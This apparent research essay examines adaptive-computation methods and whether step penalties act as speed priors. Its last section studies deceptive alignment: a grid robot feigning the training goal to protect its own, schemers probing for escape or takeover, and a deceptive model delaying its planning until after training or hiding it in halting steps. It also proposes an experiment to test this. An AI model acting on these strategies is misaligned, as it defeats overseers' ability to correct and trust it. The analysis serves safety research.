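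Shuffling the step counts among tokens gives a higher estimate of the benefit than comparing with a fixed depth. Suppose the loss on every token is 1.0 after one step, 0.6 after three and 0.5 after five. Running half the tokens for one step and half for five gives an average loss of 0.75, compared with 0.6 when every token runs for three. Varying the depth at random raises the loss in this example because the early steps reduce it most. A halting unit has to offset this increase before it improves on a fixed depth.

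Wu and colleagues found that the exit rule improved on giving every token the same depth in the same model by 0.0048 bits per byte, about a quarter of the lead. The benefit was similar in larger models, at 0.0050 for 370 million parameters and 0.0055 for 770 million. For an operator choosing between a halting unit and a fixed depth, this comparison matters more than one with random step counts, which nobody would use in practice.

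The share also depends on the baseline. After Wu and colleagues trained the random-depth model more often at low depths, the per-step model's lead fell to 0.0064. The benefit over a fixed depth was still 0.0048, or three-quarters of the lead. Shuffling the assignments worsens the result by more than this smaller lead, so with random assignments the per-step model would probably do worse than the improved baseline. The share rose because the better baseline removed most of the model's other advantage, not because the halting unit got better at choosing tokens.

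### Difficult tokens and tokens that improve

If the halting unit assigned steps purely by usefulness, the tokens whose predictions improve most would get the most steps. Wu and colleagues checked this by dividing the tokens into five equal groups by their loss after all eight steps. The table shows the results for the 140-million-parameter model, where improvement is the drop in loss from one step to eight, in nats per token.

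| Tokens by final loss | Average steps run | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 2.28 | 0.06 |
| Second fifth | 3.08 | 0.29 |
| Middle fifth | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.40 | 0.24 |
| Hardest fifth | 3.48 | 0.12 |

The halting unit gives the fewest steps to the easiest tokens, which gain almost nothing from more. It gives the most steps to the hardest fifth, but their predictions improve only about a third as much as those of the middle fifth. The two larger models show the same pattern. Like the ID numbers in the Wikipedia data, many of the hardest tokens probably cannot be predicted from the preceding text. These models seem worse at detecting such tokens than the network in Graves's example.

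Across individual tokens, the rank correlation between steps and final loss was 0.48 to 0.56, while the correlation between steps and improvement was 0.21 to 0.23. Random variation may explain part of the difference, because the improvement on a token depends on which word comes next, and the halting unit sets the number of steps before that word is known. The group averages are less affected by this variation, and they also show steps following difficulty more closely than usefulness.

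Tokens often stopped at a sensible point. In the 140-million-parameter model, tokens that stopped after three steps had gained an average of 0.028 nats from the third step and would have gained only another 0.011 from the remaining five steps combined.

Ouro's gate was much better at finding the tokens that benefit from more steps. The next table groups tokens by the step at which the gate of the 2.6-billion-parameter version stopped them, using a threshold of 5%. It gives the average loss, in nats, that each group would have after each possible number of steps.

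| Gate stopped after | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 steps | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 steps | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 steps | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In each group that ran more than one step, the last step lowered the loss by 1.14 to 1.67 nats. The next step, where there was one, would have lowered it by less than 0.05. So the gate stopped very close to the point where more computation no longer helped. At this threshold, the gate did 0.30 bits per byte better than a mix of two and three steps that had the same average number of steps but ignored differences between tokens. In the 140-million-parameter model of Wu and colleagues, the corresponding benefit, from the shuffling test, was only 0.008.

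One likely reason is that the second stage of Ouro's training teaches the gate to predict whether the loss is still falling. Ouro also gains far more from its later steps than the smaller models do, so it benefits more from choosing well which inputs get them.

However, the table does not show that these tokens needed several steps from the outset. If the gate gives a token a low probability of stopping early, Ouro's weighted loss trains that token's early predictions very little. This may explain why tokens that ran all four steps had a loss of 8.34 nats after the first step, equivalent to guessing among about 4,200 equally likely tokens. A model trained to predict as well as possible after one step might do much better on them. The gate learns which tokens improve with more steps, but its choices earlier in training also affect how much those tokens can still improve.

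### Whether the network needed so many steps

A halting unit can stop at a sensible point even when the network's procedure is slow. How much a step helps depends on what the network has learned to do in each step, and another network might reach the same answer in fewer steps. So even if the last step helped, the network may not have found the fastest method.

Addition doesn't require one step per digit, although that looks efficient because people also add long numbers one digit at a time. The fixed-step network of Fojo and colleagues added numbers of up to five digits in three steps each, so a single step can handle more than one digit. The network also solved parity in two steps, so that task doesn't require a step count that grows with the number of non-zero entries.

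The networks that took more than ten steps on a single logic gate were clearly not using the fastest method, since other networks in the same experiment could apply several gates in one step. Penalties tended to shorten computations in Graves's experiments, and the best addition networks reached perfect accuracy with a high penalty. But he found no value of τ that reliably gave the shortest successful computation across tasks. A low penalty allowed wasteful solutions, and a penalty that was too high prevented networks from learning parity and the longer logic problems.

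## Whether a step penalty is a speed prior

A step penalty has the same mathematical form as a prior, which is the main reason to expect that training with one favours fast solutions. In negative logarithms, Bayes' rule for a hypothesis h is

$$-\log P(h\,|\,\text{data}) = -\log P(\text{data}\,|\,h) \;-\; \log P(h) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, summed over the data. If the prior is proportional to $e^{-\tau \times \text{steps}}$, the second term equals τ × steps plus a constant. Minimising prediction loss plus τ × steps therefore finds the most probable hypothesis under that prior. Statisticians interpret other penalties the same way. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

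Figurnov and colleagues built probabilistic ACT on this reading, with a prior proportional to $e^{-\tau z}$ on the number of steps z. In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) state that any penalty g in reinforcement learning corresponds to an implicit prior proportional to $e^{-g}$.

The algebra is correct, but it does not specify what the hypotheses are or what counts as a step. The comparison below with Schmidhuber's and Levin's measures is mostly inferred from the published formulas, and the worked examples are invented.

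### A linear charge and a logarithmic one

Leaving program length aside, the Speed Prior weights a program in inverse proportion to its running time t. The penalty on time is therefore log t, and each doubling of t adds one bit, or 0.69 nats. A linear penalty instead increases ten times as much from 100 to 200 steps as from 10 to 20.

| Change in running time | Cost under a 1/t prior | Cost at a price of 0.01 per step |
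|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 steps | 0.69 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 100 to 200 steps | 0.69 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 1,000 to 2,000 steps | 0.69 nats | 10.00 nats |

The logarithm comes from the theory of search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, restate a result by Levin and Solomonoff about a solver that can tackle any task whose answers it can check. Such a solver needs at most about

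$$2^{\ell(A)}\; T_A$$

steps, where A is the best special-purpose program for the task, ℓ(A) is its length in bits and T_A its running time. One more bit of program and a doubling of the running time each double this bound. Levin's cost, length plus log time, is the logarithm of the product. A linear price has a different justification, which is that the thousandth step uses about as much electricity and hardware time as the tenth.

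A penalty that is linear in the number of steps can still give a speed prior. Suppose a program that runs for t steps had a weight of $2^{-\text{length}} \times e^{-\tau t}$. Strings that no program can print within t steps would then have a total probability of at most $e^{-\tau t}$, which eventually falls much faster than 1/t. Programs far slower than the fastest one would also lose their influence sooner. Up to a constant factor, this distribution has both properties that Filan and colleagues use to identify a speed prior.

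It would be much worse at learning, however. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their own variant does almost as well as one given the true source, provided that a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Its extra expected loss over n symbols is at most on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$. This works because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. A program that needs n³ steps to print n symbols gets a penalty of 3 log n bits, or about 60 bits for a million symbols. With a linear penalty of 0.001 nats per step, the total would be 10¹⁵ nats. Predicting a million binary symbols perfectly instead of guessing gains only about 693,000 nats, so the predictor would never adopt the program.

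Designers could easily correct the penalty's shape by making it logarithmic instead of linear. With PonderNet's stopping probabilities, the average of log n is as easy to compute and differentiate as the average of n. The correction would also make little difference in a model with at most four steps. A logarithmic penalty would add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 nats for the second, third and fourth steps, whereas a linear one adds the same amount for each.

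### A charge on every example

A step penalty is added for every example, so it grows with the data as the evidence does, whereas an ordinary prior is counted only once. Suppose method A takes one step more than method B on every input and predicts better by 0.0005 nats, and let τ be 0.001. After a million examples, the evidence favours A by 500 nats and the penalty favours B by 1,000. After a billion examples, the figures are 500,000 and 1,000,000. B wins however much data there is, whereas the evidence for A would eventually outweigh a prior of fixed size.

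Training programs usually average the prediction loss and the step penalty over examples instead of summing them, but this divides both by the same number, so their relative weight stays the same. A penalty on computation should keep its weight as the data grows, since every run of the network costs money no matter how much data the designers have. It therefore differs from a prior, which expresses an initial belief that evidence can correct.

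The Speed Prior's time penalty also grows with the data, because Filan and colleagues define t as the time a program takes to print the whole string, not each symbol. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of t, so doubling the steps per example from 10 to 20 adds one bit in total, whether there are a million examples or a billion.

At the scale of modern language models, an exact speed prior would have almost no effect. Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. If one model does twice as much computation per token as another, a 1/t prior favours the faster one by only 0.69 nats over the entire run. The slower model makes up for this if its loss per token is a tenth of a trillionth of a nat lower. By contrast, a linear penalty of 0.001 nats for one extra step per token would add up to 7.7 billion nats.

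A step penalty on every example is still consistent with Bayes' rule if each example's number of steps is a separate unknown with its own prior. Figurnov and colleagues set up their model this way, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes Ouro's objective as having one hidden exit step for every predicted token. With this setup, however, the prior no longer covers whole solutions to the task.

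### A prior over stopping times

Figurnov and colleagues' model places a prior only on the stopping steps. The network's parameters appear in the formula for the predictions but have no prior. PonderNet's geometric prior and Ouro's uniform prior also apply to stopping steps. In the theory of speed priors, by contrast, a hypothesis is a program that accounts for all the data, so a prior over programs can favour one method over another.

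A step penalty depends on when a network stops, not on how it reached its answer. Two networks that make the same predictions and stop after the third step on every input therefore receive the same penalty, even if one has finished a fast method and the other has cut short a slow method that would have kept refining the answer.

PonderNet's prior can give a slower network a smaller penalty. With a prior mean of ten steps, a network whose stopping steps match the prior has a smaller penalty than one that always stops after three. A prior over programs that falls with running time would never give a higher probability to the slower of two programs of equal length that print the same data. Banino and colleagues did not intend their method as a speed prior in this sense. They argue in an appendix that minimising the number of steps, subject to good performance, is not necessarily a good objective.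 They value a halting prior partly because it may make the repeated step more robust and so help the network generalise.

The uniform prior's effect depends on the kind of inference. Figurnov and colleagues look for the single best number of steps, and note that a uniform prior then leaves only the prediction loss. Ouro's objective keeps a distribution over steps, so the same prior produces the entropy reward.

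A step penalty affects the parameters indirectly, since they determine both the predictions and the halting scores. If two parameter settings have the same prediction loss under ACT, the one with the lower total ponder cost has the lower training loss. One could turn this ranking into a prior by giving each parameter setting a weight of $e^{-\tau \times \text{total steps}}$. These weights would add up to infinity, as they do for a bare 1/t prior over programs, but multiplying them by the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay would make the total finite.

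That combination is probably the closest a step penalty comes to a speed prior, but it still has no counterpart to program length. Levin complexity treats ten extra bits of program length as equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in running time. A neural network has the same number of parameters whatever it learns, and weight decay measures the size of those parameters rather than the length of the shortest description of the learned method.

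### What fits inside a step

The Speed Prior counts single instructions of a universal computer. A step in the smaller Ouro model is a pass through 24 layers, all of which run at full width whether or not they are all needed. If the first pass has unused capacity, training can move work into it from the second and save a whole step, which lowers the penalty although the network does the same useful work. Graves suspected his networks did this when they handled larger chunks of the input at once. Extra computation that runs alongside the main task without adding steps doesn't raise the penalty. The step count does limit total computation, since a token that stops after two steps has passed through only 48 layers.

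A logarithmic penalty is less sensitive to the choice of unit. Counting Ouro's layers instead of its passes multiplies every count by 24, which adds log 24 to every method's penalty and leaves the ranking of methods unchanged. A linear penalty becomes 24 times as large unless the designer also divides τ by 24.

Changing the type of computer can alter the ranking under either measure. For example, checking that a string of n symbols consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones takes on the order of n log n steps on a Turing machine with one tape, but on the order of n steps on a machine with two. Filan and colleagues therefore fix one reference computer in advance. In a looped model, training changes the repeated block and therefore what one step can do, so the unit of time changes while the model is being trained to use fewer steps.

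Time is also hard to define when a system makes random choices. Achille and Soatto give the example of a machine that has to find a string of n bits by trial and error. If n is 20, there are about a million candidates. If the machine guesses the first ten bits at random and tries every possibility for the rest, each attempt tests at most 1,024 candidates, but only about one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. The successful runs look about a thousand times shorter than a full search, although the search as a whole is no faster.

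To correct for this, Achille and Soatto divide the length of a successful run by its probability and take the lowest result, which they call the proper time. Random guessing does not lower the proper time in this example. The logarithm of the proper time is the log of the run's length plus the negative log of the run's probability, which has the same form as Levin's cost. The step penalties of ACT and PonderNet do not include this correction. The prediction loss in both methods discourages wrong guesses, but the step count measures only how long the network ran.

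### One path instead of all programs

A predictor based on the Speed Prior adds up the weights of all programs that fit the data so far. Suppose one fast program with a weight of 2⁻²⁵ predicts a 0 as the next symbol, and 64 slower programs, each with a weight of 2⁻³⁰, predict a 1. Together, the slower programs have twice the fast program's weight, so the predictor favours the 1. Minimising a penalised loss instead means searching for a single best solution, which here is the fast program.

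For a fixed set of parameters, the objective of Figurnov and colleagues is a lower bound on the best value that any choice of stopping steps could achieve. The two are equal only if the halting unit puts all its probability on the best step for every input. Gradient descent also may not find the best parameters, because it follows one path from its starting values and makes small local improvements.

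Sapunov's Sudoku experiments show how much the training path can matter. With the same final τ, his model solved more than half of the puzzles when he phased the penalty in and almost none when it applied from the first update. Under Bayes' rule, the result depends on the prior and the data, not on when during training the prior took effect. The failure comes from a single run, but the gap is far too large to treat the outcome as the most probable solution under one fixed prior.

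Penalizing computation time might still change what a system learns, whether or not the penalty matches a prior. Achille and Soatto argue that a solver that can check its answers and has no time limit can succeed by brute force without learning anything, but it must learn something to become faster. They show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information shared by the training data and the solution, so a solver that is 1,024 times faster must have taken at least ten bits from the data. This supports the hope that time pressure favors learning over exhaustive search. But the theorem does not show that gradient descent with a step penalty finds such a solver. It also assumes that the system can check its answers, which a language model predicting the next token cannot do.

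### The methods side by side

The table applies these tests to four methods and includes Schmidhuber's Speed Prior for comparison. The descriptions of the training objectives come from the published formulas, but the comparisons with the Speed Prior are inferences. All four methods are trained by gradient descent, so none of them searches over all programs.

| Method | Cost of more time | Effect of more data | What the preference applies to | Unit |
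|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | One bit per doubling | Cost grows with the log of total time | Programs | One instruction |
| ACT | Linear, apart from the remainder | Cost grows with the number of examples | Steps on each item, and indirectly the parameters | One application of the recurrent function |
| PonderNet | Linear, with a reward for spreading the stops | Cost grows with the number of examples | Stopping distribution for each input | One application of the repeated block |
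| Ouro's gate, uniform prior | None, only a cost for concentrated stops | Cost grows with the number of tokens | Stopping distribution for each token | One pass through all the layers |
| Mixture-of-depths | None, since the quota is fixed | No such term in the loss | Which tokens enter a block | One block for one token |

ACT comes closest to a speed prior, because its penalty falls as the number of steps falls, apart from small effects of the remainder. PonderNet includes a similar penalty, but its entropy reward can outweigh it. Ouro's first training stage does not favor fewer steps, and its second stage adjusts the gate only after the language model's parameters are frozen.

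Mixture-of-depths has no penalty to interpret as a speed prior. Its quota doesn't favour one solution over another for being faster, because every network with the same architecture and capacity processes the same number of tokens. One could still describe the quota as a prior that gives zero probability to any network over the limit and treats all others alike.

### Length penalties on written reasoning

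Reinforcement learning uses similar penalties for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common reward, which is 1 minus a small multiple of the text's length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in ACT, the penalty is linear and counts units that can each contain more or less useful work, but it applies only to correct answers. Massoli and colleagues show that a linear penalty on every answer amounts to a prior under which every token in the vocabulary is equally probable, so it penalizes a filler token as much as an essential one. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a linear penalty shortened a one-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Less uniform penalties have done better. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports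 that an adaptive penalty made two models' answers 28% and 40% shorter and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts most of the penalty on the parts of the reasoning that contribute least to the right answer, and reports texts 64.3% shorter with accuracy up by 5.7%. Massoli and colleagues penalize each token by how improbable a separate language model finds it. For one model, this gave 3.9 points more accuracy than a uniform penalty at almost the same length, and phrases that they count as signs of redundancy were rarer per thousand tokens than in the most accurate model trained with the uniform penalty. The form of a penalty can therefore change which reasoning a model keeps, as well as how much. These priors rank written texts, not the computations in the network that produce them, so a shorter text is only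 indirect evidence of a faster method.

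## Whether a step penalty would select against deception

A step penalty penalizes computation whatever its purpose. Some alignment researchers therefore hope it would discourage a model from reasoning about how to deceive its trainers. Their argument is about models that have goals of their own and conceal them during training.

### Why deception should take longer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation, occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, and whose objective may differ from the one used in training. Deceptive alignment is the hypothetical case in which such a model has a different objective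 and does well on the training objective so that training will not change its own objective. Once the model expects no further changes, it would pursue its own objective instead.

They illustrate the incentive with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once, so it does better by going to A twice, which preserves its objective and lets it reach B in the other three runs.

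In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that a time penalty would disfavour learned optimisers, and might prevent them from arising, while a penalty on program length would favour them. A learned optimiser takes time to search for a good action each time it runs, whereas training can tune good heuristics in advance.

Varied tasks work against the time penalty. In their simplified model, training has P bits of optimisation power for N situations that each need a different policy. It costs f(x) to produce a model that can do x bits of search when it runs, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets a total of

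$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a model that can do 20 bits of search takes up 200 of them. With ten situations, each gets 100 bits with or without the search. With 100 situations, each gets 28 bits with the search and 10 without. Twenty bits of search means picking one option in about a million, which may take many steps and so incur a large penalty. But to select against the search, the penalty has to outweigh a benefit that grows with the variety of the tasks.

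A time penalty might also favour honest optimisers over deceptive ones. The reasoning, given by Hubinger (2022) in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, is that both kinds of model have to work out how to do well at the training task, but the deceptive one also has to work out that doing well serves its own goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from the same year, compares three kinds of model.

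| Model | What it stores | What it computes on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A good stand-in for the training objective | How to do the task |
| Slow deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Why it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to do the task |
| Fast deceptive | Both objectives and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, and how to do the task |

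The fast deceptive model is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so preferences for simplicity and speed both count against it. The slow deceptive model may be shorter than the honest one, because a very simple goal takes little space. Training should then favor it only if the space it saves outweighs the time it spends rediscovering the training objective. The post's author expects storage to be more efficient in most cases, since finding one fact by search means checking several candidates, but calls this intuition vague.

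The result depends on how heavily running time is weighted against program length, and an exact speed prior may give time too little weight. Suppose that storing the training objective takes 50 bits and rediscovering it doubles the running time. Levin's measure then adds 50 bits for the honest model and only one bit for the deceptive one. A step penalty of 0.01 nats for one extra step on every example would total 10,000 nats over a million examples, far more than the 50 bits (about 35 nats) for storing the objective. A neural network's preference for simplicity has no such exact size, but the argument still seems to need a penalty that grows faster with running time than Schmidhuber's or Levin's measure does, such as a linear penalty on every example.

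The post's author suggests applying this pressure by starting with few steps per action and adding a few more only if the model can't learn the task. A deceptive model that solves the task has to do the honest model's work as well as the deception, so the honest model should fit within the limit first. This works only if each increase is smaller than the number of extra steps that deception takes. In a looped model, the smallest increase is a whole pass through the repeated layers, which may be enough for both kinds of model to fit at once.

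A limit on the longest computation also leaves spare time on easy tasks. If four tasks need 2, 3, 4 and 8 steps and the limit is eight, a model can spend an extra step on deception in each of the three easier tasks. This would raise the average from 4.25 steps to 5, so a penalty on average computation would increase. Some proponents therefore prefer to penalise the average, as ACT does. They consider deception wasted computation, like idling, and hope that training can find a model that does the same work without either.

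### A proposal to use ACT

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* states that there was no known way to let gradient descent adjust the number of steps. A commenter disagreed, proposed summing the steps' outputs weighted by halting probabilities, much as in ACT, and linked to Graves's paper.

Another comment was that this might not enforce a speed prior, because later steps could enlarge their outputs to make up for their low weights. The discussion turned to whether a network could do this when all its steps share the same parameters. One tentative suggestion was that the network might count its steps in its internal state and so behave differently late in the computation. A further comment linked to PonderNet.

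Networks can learn to exploit a penalty on expected steps, as Graves's did, but ACT's ponder cost and PonderNet's per-step loss both prevent that exploit. Designers can therefore penalise steps during training, but they still don't know whether the penalty would remove deceptive reasoning.

A more general criticism is that deep learning adjusts a network of fixed size and running time, so it never chooses between fast and slow programs. A halting unit partly addresses this by letting the running time vary, although a step penalty is not a prior over programs.

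### The size of the extra cost

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines schemers, his term for models that do well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that scheming can involve. A schemer has to conclude that good performance serves its goal and check whether the time has come to escape human control or take over. It may also sabotage its work in the meantime, which requires avoiding detection and keeping its cover stories consistent.

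Researchers who worry most about scheming tend to expect it to require little extra reasoning. A capable model may easily notice that doing well now protects its goal, and if supervision is weak, it may also easily recognise a good opportunity to act on that goal. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the initial decision to do well, but less plausible for the later checks for opportunities, at least in models only somewhat more capable than people. Developers can set traps that look like opportunities, and a schemer has to tell them apart from real ones. More sophisticated traps would force it to reason more, which would strengthen the effect of a time penalty.

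Carlsmith also makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most about 10,000 operations one after another. If deciding to scheme takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He assumes that a more complicated goal, such as honesty, takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but that both effects could be too small to matter compared with other features of training. He calls the calculation hazy and notes that it may not apply to recurrent models, or to models that reason about scheming in parallel with their task.

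Looped models raise both problems. Ten operations in Carlsmith's example are about one layer of work, which could fit into the spare capacity of a 24-layer step in the smaller Ouro model without increasing the penalty. A penalty on individual layers or operations would be more sensitive, but the penalty for a whole layer would still be the same however much useful work the layer did.

### Reasoning that a model can store

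A model with memory could reason about deception once and reuse the conclusion. Hubinger points out that the speed penalty would then apply only to the computation needed to look the conclusion up. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that saving intermediate results gives a learned algorithm more time to finish its computation, which weakens any pressure to keep running time short.

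Language models can reuse results within a text because later tokens attend to the internal states of earlier ones. If a model takes one extra step on a single token in a text of 1,000 tokens, its average rises by only 0.001 steps per token. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the loss rises by 0.00001 nats per token. The model would have to repeat the reasoning from that step in the next text unless its parameters or an external memory held the conclusion.

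Carlsmith replies that storing a conclusion in the parameters also takes up space, perhaps as much as storing a goal. Once "do well in training" is stored as a conclusion, training might preserve it and remove the goal that led to it. The result of checking for an opportunity to escape is also harder to store, because it depends on the situation. These replies do not cover a model that can write notes to itself between tasks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concedes that giving a model such memory might leave no effective speed prior, and recommends against doing so.

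### Fast solutions that generalise badly

The fastest way to answer familiar questions may be to memorise the answers. A strong preference for speed therefore favours lookup tables, which fail on inputs they do not contain. It also favours writing out a loop's steps a fixed number of times, which fails when an input needs more repetitions than any training example did.

In an example from Hubinger, spheres bounce around in a box. If the spheres in the training data collide only with near neighbours, a fast program checks only for those collisions. A simpler program checks every pair. The fast program works in training but fails when the spheres begin to mix. Hubinger counters that varied training data would include mixing, and that a moderate preference for speed, combined with a preference for simplicity, could still produce a general rule.

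He also draws on double descent, a pattern in which test performance worsens as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then improves again as it grows further. If smaller networks are treated as faster ones, the fastest network that fits the data is near the size where test performance is worst. The analogy is weaker for depth, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well. It is weaker still for a looped model, where a step penalty reduces depth without removing any parameters.

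Shallow heuristics could cause harm without any deception. The anonymous post's argument also does not rule out a model that optimises a poor proxy for the training objective without pretending to share that objective. Such a model can still behave badly when conditions change. Even if the penalty worked as its proponents hope, developers would need training data that distinguish the intended objective from simpler ones that fit the same examples.

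### When the fastest solution is to search

Because an extreme preference for speed leads to memorisation, any practical version also needs some preference for simplicity. This may again favour deceptive models, since a simple goal may be shorter than the intended one. Hubinger argues that it is therefore hard to know whether the honest model saves enough time to make up for its extra length. He still thinks that moving training towards speed would probably increase safety, but might make models less capable.

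Hubinger (2019) had raised another difficulty in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which uses minimal circuits, built from as few logic gates as possible, to represent the fastest programs. He suggests that if the tasks are varied enough, the smallest circuit may be one that learns a method for each task and then applies it. The fastest way to find a method may find a simple one that happens to be deceptive, rather than the one that runs fastest.

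He proves that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by learning, and what it learns for one of those tasks is deceptive, then combining the tasks into one gives a task whose smallest circuit is also deceptive. He does not prove that such a set exists. One commenter noted that the proof never uses any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour of the circuit.

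A more direct reply is that the fastest program would not search at all, because it could store a table with a good method for each task and select the right one. Hubinger answers that the table becomes too large when there are enough tasks, whereas a learning algorithm can handle new ones. For example, there are infinitely many convex functions (curves or surfaces shaped like a bowl), but one general method can find the minimum of any of them.

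Whether a step penalty would select against deception depends partly on how the model computes. In a comment on *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021), Paul Christiano agreed that a lookup table is always faster than learning if a program can read only the part it needs. A circuit can't do that, because all its gates operate every time. A looped model with a halting unit is somewhere in between, because the number of steps varies but every step runs the whole block.

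Carauleanu suggests that the speed penalty might also affect the inner method, since gradient descent can change everything in the network. A step penalty does count the steps of both the search and the method it finds, because both run inside the same model. But the penalty depends only on their total. Suppose the model can either take two steps to find a simple method that runs in three, or take six steps to find a faster method that runs in one. The totals are five and seven, so the penalty favours the slower method.

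### More steps after training

A step penalty discourages long computations only during training. After training, a model can still run for longer when a problem is harder, as PonderNet did on parity inputs harder than those it had trained on. A deceptive model could therefore leave most of its planning until after training, when its inputs indicated that the developers had finished changing it. During training, the penalty would apply only to the extra steps it used to recognise that it was still being trained.

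That recognition still takes some computation, which is why a step penalty might favor the honest model over the fast deceptive one. Operators can also cap the number of steps, or examine cases where the model runs unusually long. A cap may reduce accuracy on difficult inputs, and a high step count could reflect either a hard problem or hidden planning.

A model that was already deceptive might also exploit the halting unit by postponing an essential part of the task until a late step, so that stopping early would always give a poor answer. Training would then keep the extra steps because they improve the prediction, even though the model also used them for something else. The penalty can remove computation only if the model can predict about as well without it.

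### An experiment that would test the claim

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains models with a step penalty and measures the effect on their goals or on deception, though a small or recent one may exist. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) links the number of steps to refusal, a safety-related behaviour, but refusing requests is different from having a hidden goal.

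A useful experiment would need a situation in which deception would benefit the model. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this: the model's objective extends beyond the next parameter update, the model understands what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. The 2023 survey *Large Language Model Alignment* recommends designing experiments around these conditions and changing the environment between training and deployment.

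One experiment would use a small looped model and a version of the grid task. Each input would contain clues about whether training will change the model after that run. Researchers would first train the model to go to A if a change will follow and to B otherwise. They would then continue training only on inputs where a change will follow, rewarding the model for reaching A. A model that always goes to A would earn the same reward as one that goes there only when a change will follow, but only the second would need to read the clues.

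The number of clues would control how much extra reasoning the model needs. In an easy version, one clue would state whether a change will follow. In harder versions, the model would have to combine four or eight clues, which is meant to take at least one more step than finding the route to A. Researchers would have to check this on the trained model, because it may still combine several clues in one step. If the argument is right, the penalty should make the model less likely to go to B after training when the clues take extra steps, and have little effect when they don't.

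Training without a penalty may also weaken the original behaviour, because the model never goes to B during that training. A halting unit further complicates the comparison because, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* points out, it determines which steps receive training as well as when the model stops. The experiment would therefore need several versions of the second training stage, all starting from the same model.

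| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | How much of the behaviour ordinary further training removes |
| Halting unit, no price on steps | The effect of adding a halting unit |
| Halting unit with a price on steps | The additional effect of the penalty |
| No halting unit, with each step's loss weighted as in the penalised version | Whether training early steps more would explain the result |

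A per-step loss with a simple penalty on the expected number of steps would suit this test better than PonderNet's geometric prior, which also rewards spreading the stopping points across steps. The researchers would also report the number of steps run and compare models with equal accuracy on A. They should keep training the whole network while the penalty applies. In *RecurTrace* (2026), ACT and PonderNet penalties applied on top of a frozen model made it stop after one step at every penalty strength tried. The researchers could learn nothing from such a result about which goals the penalty favours. Phasing in the penalty, as Sapunov did with Sudoku, could reduce the risk of a similar outcome.

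Going to A after training would not by itself prove that the model had become honest, because the penalty might only have removed its ability to read the clues. Researchers could check this by asking the model separately whether a change will follow, and by giving it more steps at test time. If the model went to B again when given more steps, the penalty would have suppressed the behaviour without removing the goal. Tests on larger grids would show whether the model also went back to B when unfamiliar inputs made it run longer.

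This first design gives the model a conditional rule, so it tests whether a penalty can remove deceptive behaviour, not whether it can prevent deception from developing. A harder version would teach the model to value reaching B and tell it how training works, but leave it to infer that going to A protects that goal. Training many such models from different starting points, with and without a step penalty, would show whether the penalty changes how often they make that inference.
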